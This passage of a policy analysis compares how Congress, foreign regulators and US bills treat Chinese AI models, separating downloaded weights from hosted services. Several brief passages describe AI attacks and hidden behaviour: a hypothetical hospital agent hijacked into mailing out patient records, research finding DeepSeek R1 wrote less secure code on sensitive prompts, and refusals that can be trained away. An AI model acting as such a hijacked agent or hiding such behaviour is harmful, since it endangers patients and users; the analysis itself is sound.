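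The select committee's background note also stated that open-weight models "lack guardrails to mitigate the consequences of bad actors". This is wrong as a general description, because many open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, refuse harmful requests when released, though anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The note then called for a stronger American open-weight strategy, but if open weights were dangerous simply because they had no guardrails, American ones would be dangerous too.

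### What the three companies told Congress

On 20 November 2026 the committees published their joint report, titled "Beijing's AI Playbook" according to Bot Mutiny. The 50-page report has a classified annex. Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash had all supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees presented the three companies as examples of a wider trend. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three had broken the law.

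| Company | Chinese models in use | Reported scale | Replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen on servers in the US | About 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and 250,000 case summaries a day | No public estimate |
| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5, as the base of Composer 2 | Its flagship model | "Plans to explore" a phase-out, with no timetable |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in running costs for each family | Up to six months for one embedded model; almost immediately for most others |

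Airbnb's arrangement is the clearest test of what Moolenaar said in April. The work ran on servers in the United States, so Alibaba received none of the conversations or case records. If Airbnb had sent the work to Alibaba's API, Alibaba could have received up to 330,000 of them a day, many with names, addresses and travel dates.

Chesky's statement that Airbnb is not Alibaba's customer establishes this. The location of a server is not quite enough, because Alibaba's cloud division has data centres in Virginia and California. Airbnb and its server provider hold the remaining copies, which American authorities can demand.

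IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of the report, states that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly lowers the chance of a company's user data going directly to China. This is the clearest separation of weights from hosted service in the congressional texts, and it corrects what Moolenaar had suggested seven months earlier.

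According to the newsletter Natural 20, Moonshot said that Anysphere's Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. Moonshot also said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. Such a partnership may bring the developer some money, but it does not by itself give it the code that programmers write in Cursor.

The committees' stronger complaint about Cursor was that its customers did not know they were using Kimi until an outside developer identified it. A bank that had decided not to use Chinese models could have bought Composer 2 without realising that it was built on one. Anysphere was responsible for that and could have prevented it with a sentence in its launch announcement. Constantin notes that the company's technical report does name Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. The committees want buyers to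 get an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would address this problem directly.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers, and 25 model families had passed the company's threshold for serious use. The threshold was only $5,000 per family, so the 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000, though they may have cost far more. The number of families therefore doesn't show how heavily DoorDash depended on them, and neither does the fact that it paid nothing to China. The time needed to replace them is a better measure, and DoorDash estimated that most of its uses could switch almost at once.

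### Where the November report still merges them

The committees' five findings cover all three meanings of "Chinese AI". The first concerns weights. The committees found that companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but that this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company might download a model hundreds of times for testing while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers. Download counts also don't show where customers' data goes.

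The second finding is that these models are attractive because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best. In the ranking the committees used, the highest American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This is evidence about the market, not about a security risk, and it helps explain why Airbnb had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

The third finding, on distillation, is about developers. The committees added that American data-labelling firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories, a figure they took from Forbes and did not confirm. If the figure is right, Chinese developers get some of their American help through ordinary purchases from willing sellers, which Airbnb's use of Qwen does not affect.

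The committees' fourth finding is about Beijing's strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes China's State Council, which instructed that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built, and researchers at a state academy, who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate, and to reports that Beijing might restrict overseas access to its best models. These are reasons to worry about the next version of a model, but not about copies companies already have, as IANS points out.

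The fifth finding again concerns the weights, and covers models that can build exploits, safeguards that cost little to remove, and behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. The committees cited research showing that "some Chinese models" wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The best-known study, by CrowdStrike, found this behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller version of that model. Only testing would show whether the Qwen model Airbnb uses or Cursor's Composer 2 does the same.

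The chairmen's foreword mixes these findings together. When a company adopts a model, they wrote, "it also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", and increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing". The first claim is true of whatever the developer trained into the weights, while the second is about the developer's position today. Together they suggest that Beijing still influences a model in Airbnb's customer service, but Alibaba's influence on that copy ended with the download. Airbnb has since customised the model and can replace it.

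The foreword also compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, as Lehane had compared DeepSeek with Huawei the year before. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be worse in one respect, because people can rename them and build them into other products, and Composer 2 is evidence of this. But a phone network's supplier normally provides maintenance and updates for years, which gives it repeated opportunities to interfere, whereas a company with its own copy of Qwen needs nothing more from Alibaba. Replacing that copy also doesn't require anyone to remove equipment from towers. The chairmen warned that replacing models "can take months of work", but DoorDash estimated that it would take that long for only one embedded model.

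The committees' evidence about the Chinese army has a similar weakness. IANS reports that in July an army tender for a cyber training facility required that DeepSeek be integrated, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees observed that major American companies use some of the same model families.

Like the earlier procurement records, the tenders are mainly evidence that the army finds the models useful. They provide no evidence about the American companies' copies, which the army cannot access. The second project also supports the case for self-hosting, since the army evidently expects the models to work on a network that their developers cannot access.

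The House Select Committee on China announced its findings in a press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), with the headline claim that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The release described the investigation as covering how companies "purchase and acquire" the models, although Airbnb and DoorDash had purchased nothing from a Chinese developer. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. That may be true of some, but Airbnb had kept its data away from Alibaba by running the model in the United States.

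The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Of the three, only Anysphere is publicly known to be considering giving up Chinese models. It cited "geopolitical risk" to the committees, not data or a fault in Kimi.

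## What does a ban on the app or service cover?

The House committees could only recommend limits on Chinese models, but regulators and security agencies in other countries had been restricting DeepSeek since January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) surveys the first year of these measures. Christakis reports investigations in 13 European jurisdictions and bans on using DeepSeek on government devices from Washington to Canberra. Most of the debate was about DeepSeek's own chatbot, but the measures differ in their wording and in what they leave out.

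| Measure | What it covers | Harm named | Copy on the user's own server | Third-party host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of data about people in Italy | Breaches of data protection law | Not covered | Not covered | Still in force a year later |
| South Korea, February 2025 | New downloads of the app | Sharing data abroad without telling users | Not covered | Not covered | DeepSeek made changes; downloads resumed in April 2025 |
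| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek products and web services on government systems | Data collection and foreign government orders | Exempt on conditions | Unclear | Still on the official list in 2026 |
| Berlin, June 2025 | The app in Apple's and Google's German stores | Unlawful transfer of data to China | Not covered | Not covered | Apple and Google declined |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | DeepSeek products and web services, including the API | Chinese state access and poor app security | Exempt on conditions | Unclear | Regulated bodies must rate the threat as high |

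### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked for people who had already registered. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

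The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), applies to two DeepSeek companies and the service they run through an "app, website, software and related services". The API is probably one of the related services. If so, DeepSeek would also breach the order by processing an Italian patient's details received through a startup's tool.

The order does not cover an Italian office that runs R1 on its own server or rents it from AWS, because neither DeepSeek company processes any data in those cases. The Garante did not need to exempt downloaded models because it prohibited only processing by the DeepSeek companies, whereas a rule against "using DeepSeek" has to specify which uses it covers. The order also does not forbid Italians to use the website. If a manager in Milan pastes a contract into it, only DeepSeek breaches the order, though her employer has its own duties under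 the GDPR.

Most of the Garante's reasons concerned how DeepSeek had treated its users and the regulator. DeepSeek had not answered the Garante's main questions, given a legal basis for each use of data or appointed a representative in the EU, and it had published its privacy policy only in English. The Garante also found that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's security requirements, but it spent only one sentence on this finding and did not analyse Chinese law. The other breaches were easier to prove because they involved simple facts, such as whether DeepSeek had a representative.

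Christakis reports that the order was still in force a year later. By then DeepSeek had corrected some of the faults by adding a section for European users to its privacy policy and, in late May 2025, appointing an EU representative after the Greek regulator took action. Breaking the order can bring fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to impose on a company with no office in the EU. The order also does not require internet providers to block the site.

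### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek with a milder measure. It wrote to the company on 31 January 2025, and by 10 February DeepSeek had appointed a law firm as its representative in the country. On the commission's advice, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app on 15 February. People who already had the app or used the website could keep using the service, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The commission asked them not to enter personal details.

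The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek, in its first month in South Korea, had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users or mentioning it in its privacy policy (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). One of the Chinese companies, Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts as well as technical data. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to deal with security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission replied that this did not require sending prompts, and DeepSeek blocked the transfers from 10 April.

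The commission estimated that 1.5 million users were affected, according to Radio Free Asia. That figure seems to be the app's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app every day 30 times. The number of different people may have been much lower.

The commission faulted DeepSeek for sending user data abroad without telling users or obtaining their permission, not for the transfer itself. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* quotes Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, who pointed out that services like ChatGPT also transfer data abroad.

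DeepSeek gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training, began checking ages and published its privacy policy in Korean. It also named the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfer. Downloads resumed on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, although the commission had not yet confirmed that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. Users' prompts still went to DeepSeek in China, so the changes did little to protect anyone who feared that the Chinese government would read them.

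DeepSeek had good reasons to cooperate. It told the commission that the South Korean market was important to it, and the commission had a record of severe penalties. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that in 2024 the commission fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won, about $1.4 million, for passing shoppers' details to foreign sellers without disclosing it. In a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, the commission ordered a model deleted, citing an illegal data transfer to China, though such an order could not delete copies of a published model that other people had already downloaded.

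The commission did not extend its objections to the weights. In March 2025, while downloads of the app were still suspended, the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-su, told reporters that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", as long as government agencies watched for security problems. Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* (2025), which reported the remark, gives DeepSeek's model and Llama as examples of open source. South Korean guidance on generative AI, as summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim, also treats using a commercial service and deploying a public model as separate approaches.

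### Berlin's notices and the meaning of "transfer"

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the EU's legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christakis reports that both companies declined to remove it. Removal would have stopped new downloads from their German stores, but the website, the API and installed copies of the app would have kept working.

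Article 16 gave Kamp little power, because it only allows people to report illegal content. The platform has to examine the report but can disagree with it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an article in which Christakis argues that Article 9 was the proper tool, since an order under it is binding and open to appeal. He would use such orders as a last resort against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate. Apple and Google would not then have to judge a complicated privacy dispute.

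He also thinks Berlin accused DeepSeek of the wrong offence. Kamp relied on Article 46 of the GDPR, which requires safeguards when a company transfers personal data to a country whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, sending data counts as a transfer only if the sender is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, the sender discloses the data to a separate organisation, and the recipient is outside the EU.

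When someone in Berlin types a prompt into DeepSeek's app, the user, not a company, sends it to DeepSeek, so the conditions are not met. The first example in the guidelines is a case of this kind.

The label "transfer" matters because a company accused of an unlawful transfer can reply that it made no transfer, and a court that agrees might cancel the measure without considering whether the data was safe. The label also suggests the wrong remedy. Companies often make transfers lawful by signing a standard contract in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data, but DeepSeek has no European sender to sign with.

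Christakis would rely instead on the GDPR's other duties, and thinks the duty to keep data secure is especially important given China's laws. The Garante had relied on these duties in January and did not accuse DeepSeek of an unlawful transfer, so its order avoids the problem.

Kamp's argument starts from the purpose of the transfer rules, which is to preserve the GDPR's protection when people's data goes abroad. The EU has not recognised China's protections as adequate. She added that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users cannot enforce their rights in China as they can in the EU. DeepSeek had not given her office convincing evidence that German users' data was as safe in China as in the EU.

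Users face the same danger whether their data goes to China directly or through an office in Dublin. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data. But the regulator could treat TikTok's Irish company as the sender of that data.

Christakis has the better argument about the first step, from the user to DeepSeek, especially since Europe's regulators wrote the guidelines. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, which could take Kamp's view. Kamp may still be right about later steps. Her office also said that the service transfers data to "Chinese data processors". If these are separate companies, each disclosure could meet all three conditions, and DeepSeek's privacy policy mentions a possible "transfer that we or a third-party make". Berlin would need evidence like South Korea's findings about Volcano, but those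 findings concern Korean users.

### The exemptions in Australia and the Czech Republic

News reports that Australia had banned "DeepSeek" from government devices did not make clear whether the ban covered the weights. On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, directed federal bodies to remove all "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" and prevent their use. She cited DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the risk that a foreign government could give the company orders about that data, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*.

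The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* both define DeepSeek products, applications and web services as everything "supplied directly or indirectly" by DeepSeek or its related companies. Both exclude open-source language models if the entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system and appropriate mitigations are in place. The two definitions are almost identical in wording, so they very probably come from the federal direction.

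The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, included a similar exemption in its July 2025 *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*. The warning covers products, websites and web services from one of DeepSeek's Hangzhou companies or any related company. It expressly includes the API, because people may not realise that another firm's product sends their data to DeepSeek. It exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is public and they run locally with no way to communicate with DeepSeek's servers.

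NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025) explains that the warning requires operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems to rate the threat as "high" in their risk assessments and respond to it, but is not a ban and gives the general public no new duties. The ban on state-owned devices comes from a separate government resolution of 9 July, which has greater legal force.

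Many of NÚKIB's reasons apply only to the mobile app. The iPhone version switched off a protection against sending unencrypted data, and it used an outdated encryption method with the keys written into the app's code. The Android version had a flaw that let malicious apps show fake login screens. NÚKIB also cited Chinese law and a long hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry, which it attributed to a group linked to Chinese intelligence. A copy of R1 on a Czech server has none of the app's defects, and its prompts are not stored where the Chinese government could demand them. It still has the political bias that NÚKIB describes, but the agency called this "beyond the justification for this warning".

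At one point NÚKIB failed to distinguish the API from the weights. It noted that companies such as Lenovo and Tencent had built R1 into their products, predicted that Western companies would do the same, and thought it very likely that some data would reach DeepSeek as a result. This is true of companies that use the API, but a company that runs R1 itself need not send DeepSeek any data.

The Australian and Czech exemptions both include a condition about the "entire codebase" that R1 might not meet. R1 qualifies if the phrase means the software an agency needs to run the model, but not if it means everything that went into making the model, including the training data. Most other well-known open-weight models would also fail under the second reading. NÚKIB must have meant something like the first, because its exemption is specifically for DeepSeek's models and would otherwise cover nothing.

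The rules are also unclear when another company hosts the weights. If a Victorian department rents R1 from AWS, DeepSeek arguably supplies the model "indirectly", and officials could disagree about whether Amazon's cloud is "a government system". The Czech warning covers what DeepSeek and its related companies provide, so AWS's service seems to fall outside it, but its exemption mentions only local copies. A cautious official might therefore refuse to use R1 on AWS even though doing so sends no data to China.

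Australia has since moved towards general lists of forbidden software. According to the Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025), Queensland adopted and repealed a DeepSeek policy in February 2025 and replaced it with a policy on restricted applications. In October 2025 the federal government told its departments to remove everything on a new Deny List, as Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reports. The direction on DeepSeek still appears in the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, alongside a direction from February 2026.

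### Is leaving out the weights a gap?

If the aim is to keep data from reaching China, these measures are right not to cover the weights. Banning a department in Canberra from running R1 on its own server would deprive it of a useful model without protecting any data. In the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), computer scientist Jonathan Kummerfeld called the ban prudent for the chatbot and added that Australians could still use DeepSeek's discoveries to build their own systems.

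Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide also distinguished the app from the model in comments published by Scimex (2025), a science news service. He thought governments had banned the app because it came from China, not because of anything specific it did. This is too broad, because South Korea found that DeepSeek had shared prompts without telling users, and NÚKIB listed specific flaws in the app. Chinese jurisdiction was still clearly a large part of the Australian and Czech cases.

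Banning the service does little to address problems in the weights. When Taiwan banned government departments from using DeepSeek's service in February 2025, it cited concerns about both censorship and data, according to Insurance Journal. A department that switched to its own copy of R1 would solve the data problem but would still get the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model.

Hijacking is a more practical danger. Suppose a Czech hospital blocks all connections to DeepSeek's servers and runs R1 locally as an agent that reads incoming email. The hospital meets the network condition in NÚKIB's exemption, but someone who hijacks the agent can have it send patient records to a different address. Australia's requirement for "appropriate mitigations" could cover this, but neither country explains what safeguards a local model needs.

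CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, gives better advice, which is to block a local model's external communication. The *Warning* wrongly claims that the model itself can send web requests, when only the software around it can, but the precaution works against both a hijacker and malicious code. A rule about DeepSeek would be an odd place to require this precaution, because attackers can also hijack agents built on other companies' models.

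Some of the gaps leave data unprotected. South Korea's suspension did not affect copies of the app already on people's phones, and Berlin's notices would not have either. South Australia's ruling does not apply to employees' personal devices, though agencies that let staff use these devices for official data must assess the risk. An employee who pastes a government document into DeepSeek at home can cause the same leak as one who does it at work, so the instruction not to do this matters as much as removing the app.

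Christakis points out that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% during the period of greatest regulatory pressure. He concludes that European enforcement depends on companies wanting access to the European market enough to obey its rules, and that DeepSeek could do without that access. The contrast with South Korea supports him. But a worldwide download figure is weak evidence about whether each measure worked where it applied. Australia's direction covered government systems, and it could fully succeed without affecting downloads in Africa. Judging Italy's order would require knowing how many Italians stopped using the service.

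A ban that names DeepSeek also leaves out other Chinese services. A Czech hospital could switch from DeepSeek's API to Moonshot's, and its data would still go to a Chinese company. In September 2025 NÚKIB issued a broader warning about products that transfer data to China or that someone there can administer remotely, whichever company makes them. Regulated bodies have to include this threat in their risk assessments too. The warning would cover Moonshot's API if it sends the hospital's data to China, but not a copy of Kimi on the hospital's own server with no outside connection.

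## What happens when a rule targets the developer or its country?

Most foreign bans apply to services DeepSeek provides, and the Australian and Czech ones exempt some copies that users run themselves. American lawmakers have also tried to write rules covering anything developed by DeepSeek or any Chinese company. Such a rule can apply to a copy of R1 on an American server even though the copy sends nothing to China.

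We can compare the American texts by applying each one to the same four uses of R1. A government employee opens DeepSeek's official app on an office phone. A colleague uses R1 on Amazon's Bedrock. Another colleague uses R1 1776, the version that Perplexity retrained to answer censored questions, on an American server. A university researcher downloads R1's weights to study them.

### Three bills that have not passed

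The U.S. House of Representatives' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), a bill that 18 members introduced on 7 February 2025, would make federal agencies remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their systems. This definition covers a successor only if it comes from the hedge fund High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns. The definition suits the aim described by one sponsor, Darin LaHood, who said the bill would "ban the app from federal workers' phones", according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*.

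The bill fits the other uses less well. R1 on Bedrock is probably outside it, because Amazon runs the service and DeepSeek made only the model. R1 1776 is even further outside. The researcher is unaffected unless she works for a federal agency, and the bill has an exception for security researchers. Even DeepSeek's own API is a doubtful case, since the word "service" appears only in the part about successors. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

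Some states moved faster because their governors could act alone. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York banned it from state-managed devices and networks on 10 February. Both governors were concerned with the app, so their bans did not cover the weights.

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after it became law. His office described DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The app collects data and the model was cheap, but a ban on importing the model is poorly suited to stopping the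 app from collecting data.

TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The criminal penalties for importing apply only to people who act willfully. TechInformed is surely right about downloads from a server in China. But American companies have had copies of R1 since early 2025, and if the researcher's copy comes from a server in Virginia, nothing crosses a border. The bill defines "export" but not "importation", so it is unclear whether she has imported anything.

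Amazon could probably keep running the copy it already has, since the clause bans importing a model but not using one. Perplexity could probably keep using R1 1776, which it made in the United States. The ban would therefore mainly affect later Chinese models, because the first American to bring one into the country would be breaking the law.

The bill's export clause would forbid sending China any intellectual property that "could be used to contribute" to AI, and the definition of intellectual property includes anything under copyright. DeepSeek can train on what people type, so an American who pasted her own essay into its app might be exporting it illegally. Perplexity might break the same clause by publishing R1 1776 where people in China can download it. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle innovation and damage American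 technical dominance, and definitions this broad support their case. In July 2026, PolicySoup also listed Hawley's bill as in committee.

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Rick Scott and Gary Peters, would apply only to federal agencies. A procurement council would list all AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agencies would then have to consider removing listed AI "provided by" an entity from one of those countries, or by another entity at least 20% owned by such entities.

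The change from "developed" to "provided" matters for R1 on Bedrock. The council would list R1 because DeepSeek developed it, but agencies would have no duty to consider removing it from Bedrock, because Amazon provides it there. Agencies would have to consider removing DeepSeek's own app, but they would not have to remove it. The bill does not mention derivatives. A model's owner can ask the council to take it off the list by certifying that no adversary developed it. Perplexity could try this for R1 1776, but the bill gives no test for how much retraining makes a model American.

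The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines a "foreign adversary" as a country and has a separate term for companies based there. Under a literal reading, the council would list only AI that the Chinese state had developed, so R1 would not be listed. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this.

PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists the House version of the bill, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced, as still in committee in June 2026. Krishnamoorthi had also tried to add the bill's text to the annual defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. Congress included a ban on DeepSeek in that year's defence act, but with different wording.

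### The ban that Congress enacted

President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The full definition, in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*), covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer, or by a company that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in.

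The ban depends on who developed the model, so it applies no matter who runs it. A Pentagon office cannot use R1 even on Bedrock or on a server with no internet connection. The ban also covers the small models that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama, though most of the work in them is American. Contractors may not use these models to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can use them for other work. The researcher may therefore download R1 on her own account but needs a waiver to use it for a Pentagon contract. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, intelligence operations and mission-critical work.

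R1 1776 is the hard case because Perplexity could say it developed the model, while a cautious official could say DeepSeek did most of the developing. The act does not define "successor", and its grammar suggests that a successor must also come from DeepSeek or High-Flyer. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects "potentially complex questions" about the term. It also warns that contractors may have to certify that they comply, and that the government can sue over a false certificate. A contractor using a derivative whose legal status is unclear therefore has good reason to drop it without waiting for the question to be settled.

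For every other Chinese developer, Congress required only that the secretary "consider issuing" guidance on models that pose a national security risk. The contractor ban extends to those models only if the secretary issues that guidance. Two prominent summaries leave out this condition. Freshfields includes all China-based companies in the definition of covered AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A contractor who relied on either would wrongly conclude that Congress had banned Qwen and Kimi.

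The same act also has a narrower ban for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" on national security systems. A CIA analyst could therefore run R1's weights on an agency server, because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon, but a Pentagon analyst could not. There is no obvious security reason for the difference.

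The table below assumes that the people in the first three columns work for a body that the measure covers.

| Measure | Official app | R1 on Bedrock | R1 1776 on an American server | Researcher's download | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Agencies must remove it | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed outside federal agencies | In committee, July 2026 |
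| New York's ban | Banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Announced February 2025 |
| Hawley's bill | No clear answer | Existing copies probably allowed | Use probably allowed; publishing it may count as export | No answer if the copy is already in the US | In committee, July 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Agencies must consider removing it | Listed, but no duty to consider removal | No answer | Allowed outside federal agencies | House version in committee, June 2026 |
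| Defence act, section 1532 | Banned | Banned | No clear answer | Banned for Pentagon contracts without a waiver | Law since December 2025 |
| Defence act, section 6604 | Banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Law since December 2025 |

### What the Entity List does

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, but not what they may receive from it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that when the department added the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six related or neighbouring companies in November 2026, it required a licence to supply them with "all items subject to the EAR". The EAR are the American export regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. The department reviews licence applications under a "presumption of denial", so it will normally refuse them.

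Placing an AI developer on the Entity List makes it harder for the developer to buy American chips, but it does not stop Americans from downloading files the developer has published. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and about 20 months later anyone in the United States could download GLM-5.3, a model it released after the listing. CAISI, which belongs to the same department that listed Zhipu, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 to test them. In one paragraph of its November foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee mentions both that Zhipu is on the Entity List and that its weights are publicly available.

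Zhipu's case shows that listing a Chinese lab does not cut off U.S. access to downloaded weights, contrary to two press reports. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026), a source close to the administration said that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* likewise took a listing to mean that Americans would need a licence to access Kimi.

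The claim is stronger for companies that deal directly with the developer. A customer who sends controlled technical data in a prompt to a Chinese API might need a licence, although buying answers from the API is not in itself an export. A cloud company that wants to host Kimi K3 usually needs an agreement with Moonshot, and its engineers would have to be careful about any unpublished technology they shared. Some hosts would probably decide the model was not worth the legal work. The word "effectively" may then be fair as a prediction of how cautious companies would behave, but the law would not require them to behave that way.

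Treasury sanctions could do more, since they can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all, including by paying for its API. But the 1977 law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has established whether model weights qualify.

A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The panel gave its approval in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an account of the same Reuters report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry,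 responded by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to contain Chinese companies.

House Republicans asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies. This is a weaker measure, since a listing brings no immediate ban, as the South China Morning Post notes. It would also change nothing for DeepSeek under section 1532, which already bans the company's models by name.

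### What officials considered and dropped in 2025

Axios, citing unnamed sources, describes four measures that officials considered in 2025. One was adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. Another was a public warning from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office about threats from those labs, which would not have been binding but would have discouraged American companies from using their models.

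The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. It targeted the hosted service and would have given hosts a strong reason to add filters and restrict what agents could do. But no host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, so Amazon might well have stopped offering R1 rather than accept that liability.

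The last proposal was a set of draft Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-source models, under the department's powers to protect supply chains. The department had used those powers in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That software depended on regular updates from Kaspersky and had deep access to customers' computers. A downloaded copy of R1 gets no updates from DeepSeek, so the department would have needed a different argument, such as one about hidden flaws or dependence on future versions.

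Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials later left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Axios reports that officials more worried about national security gained influence.

### The argument after Kimi K3

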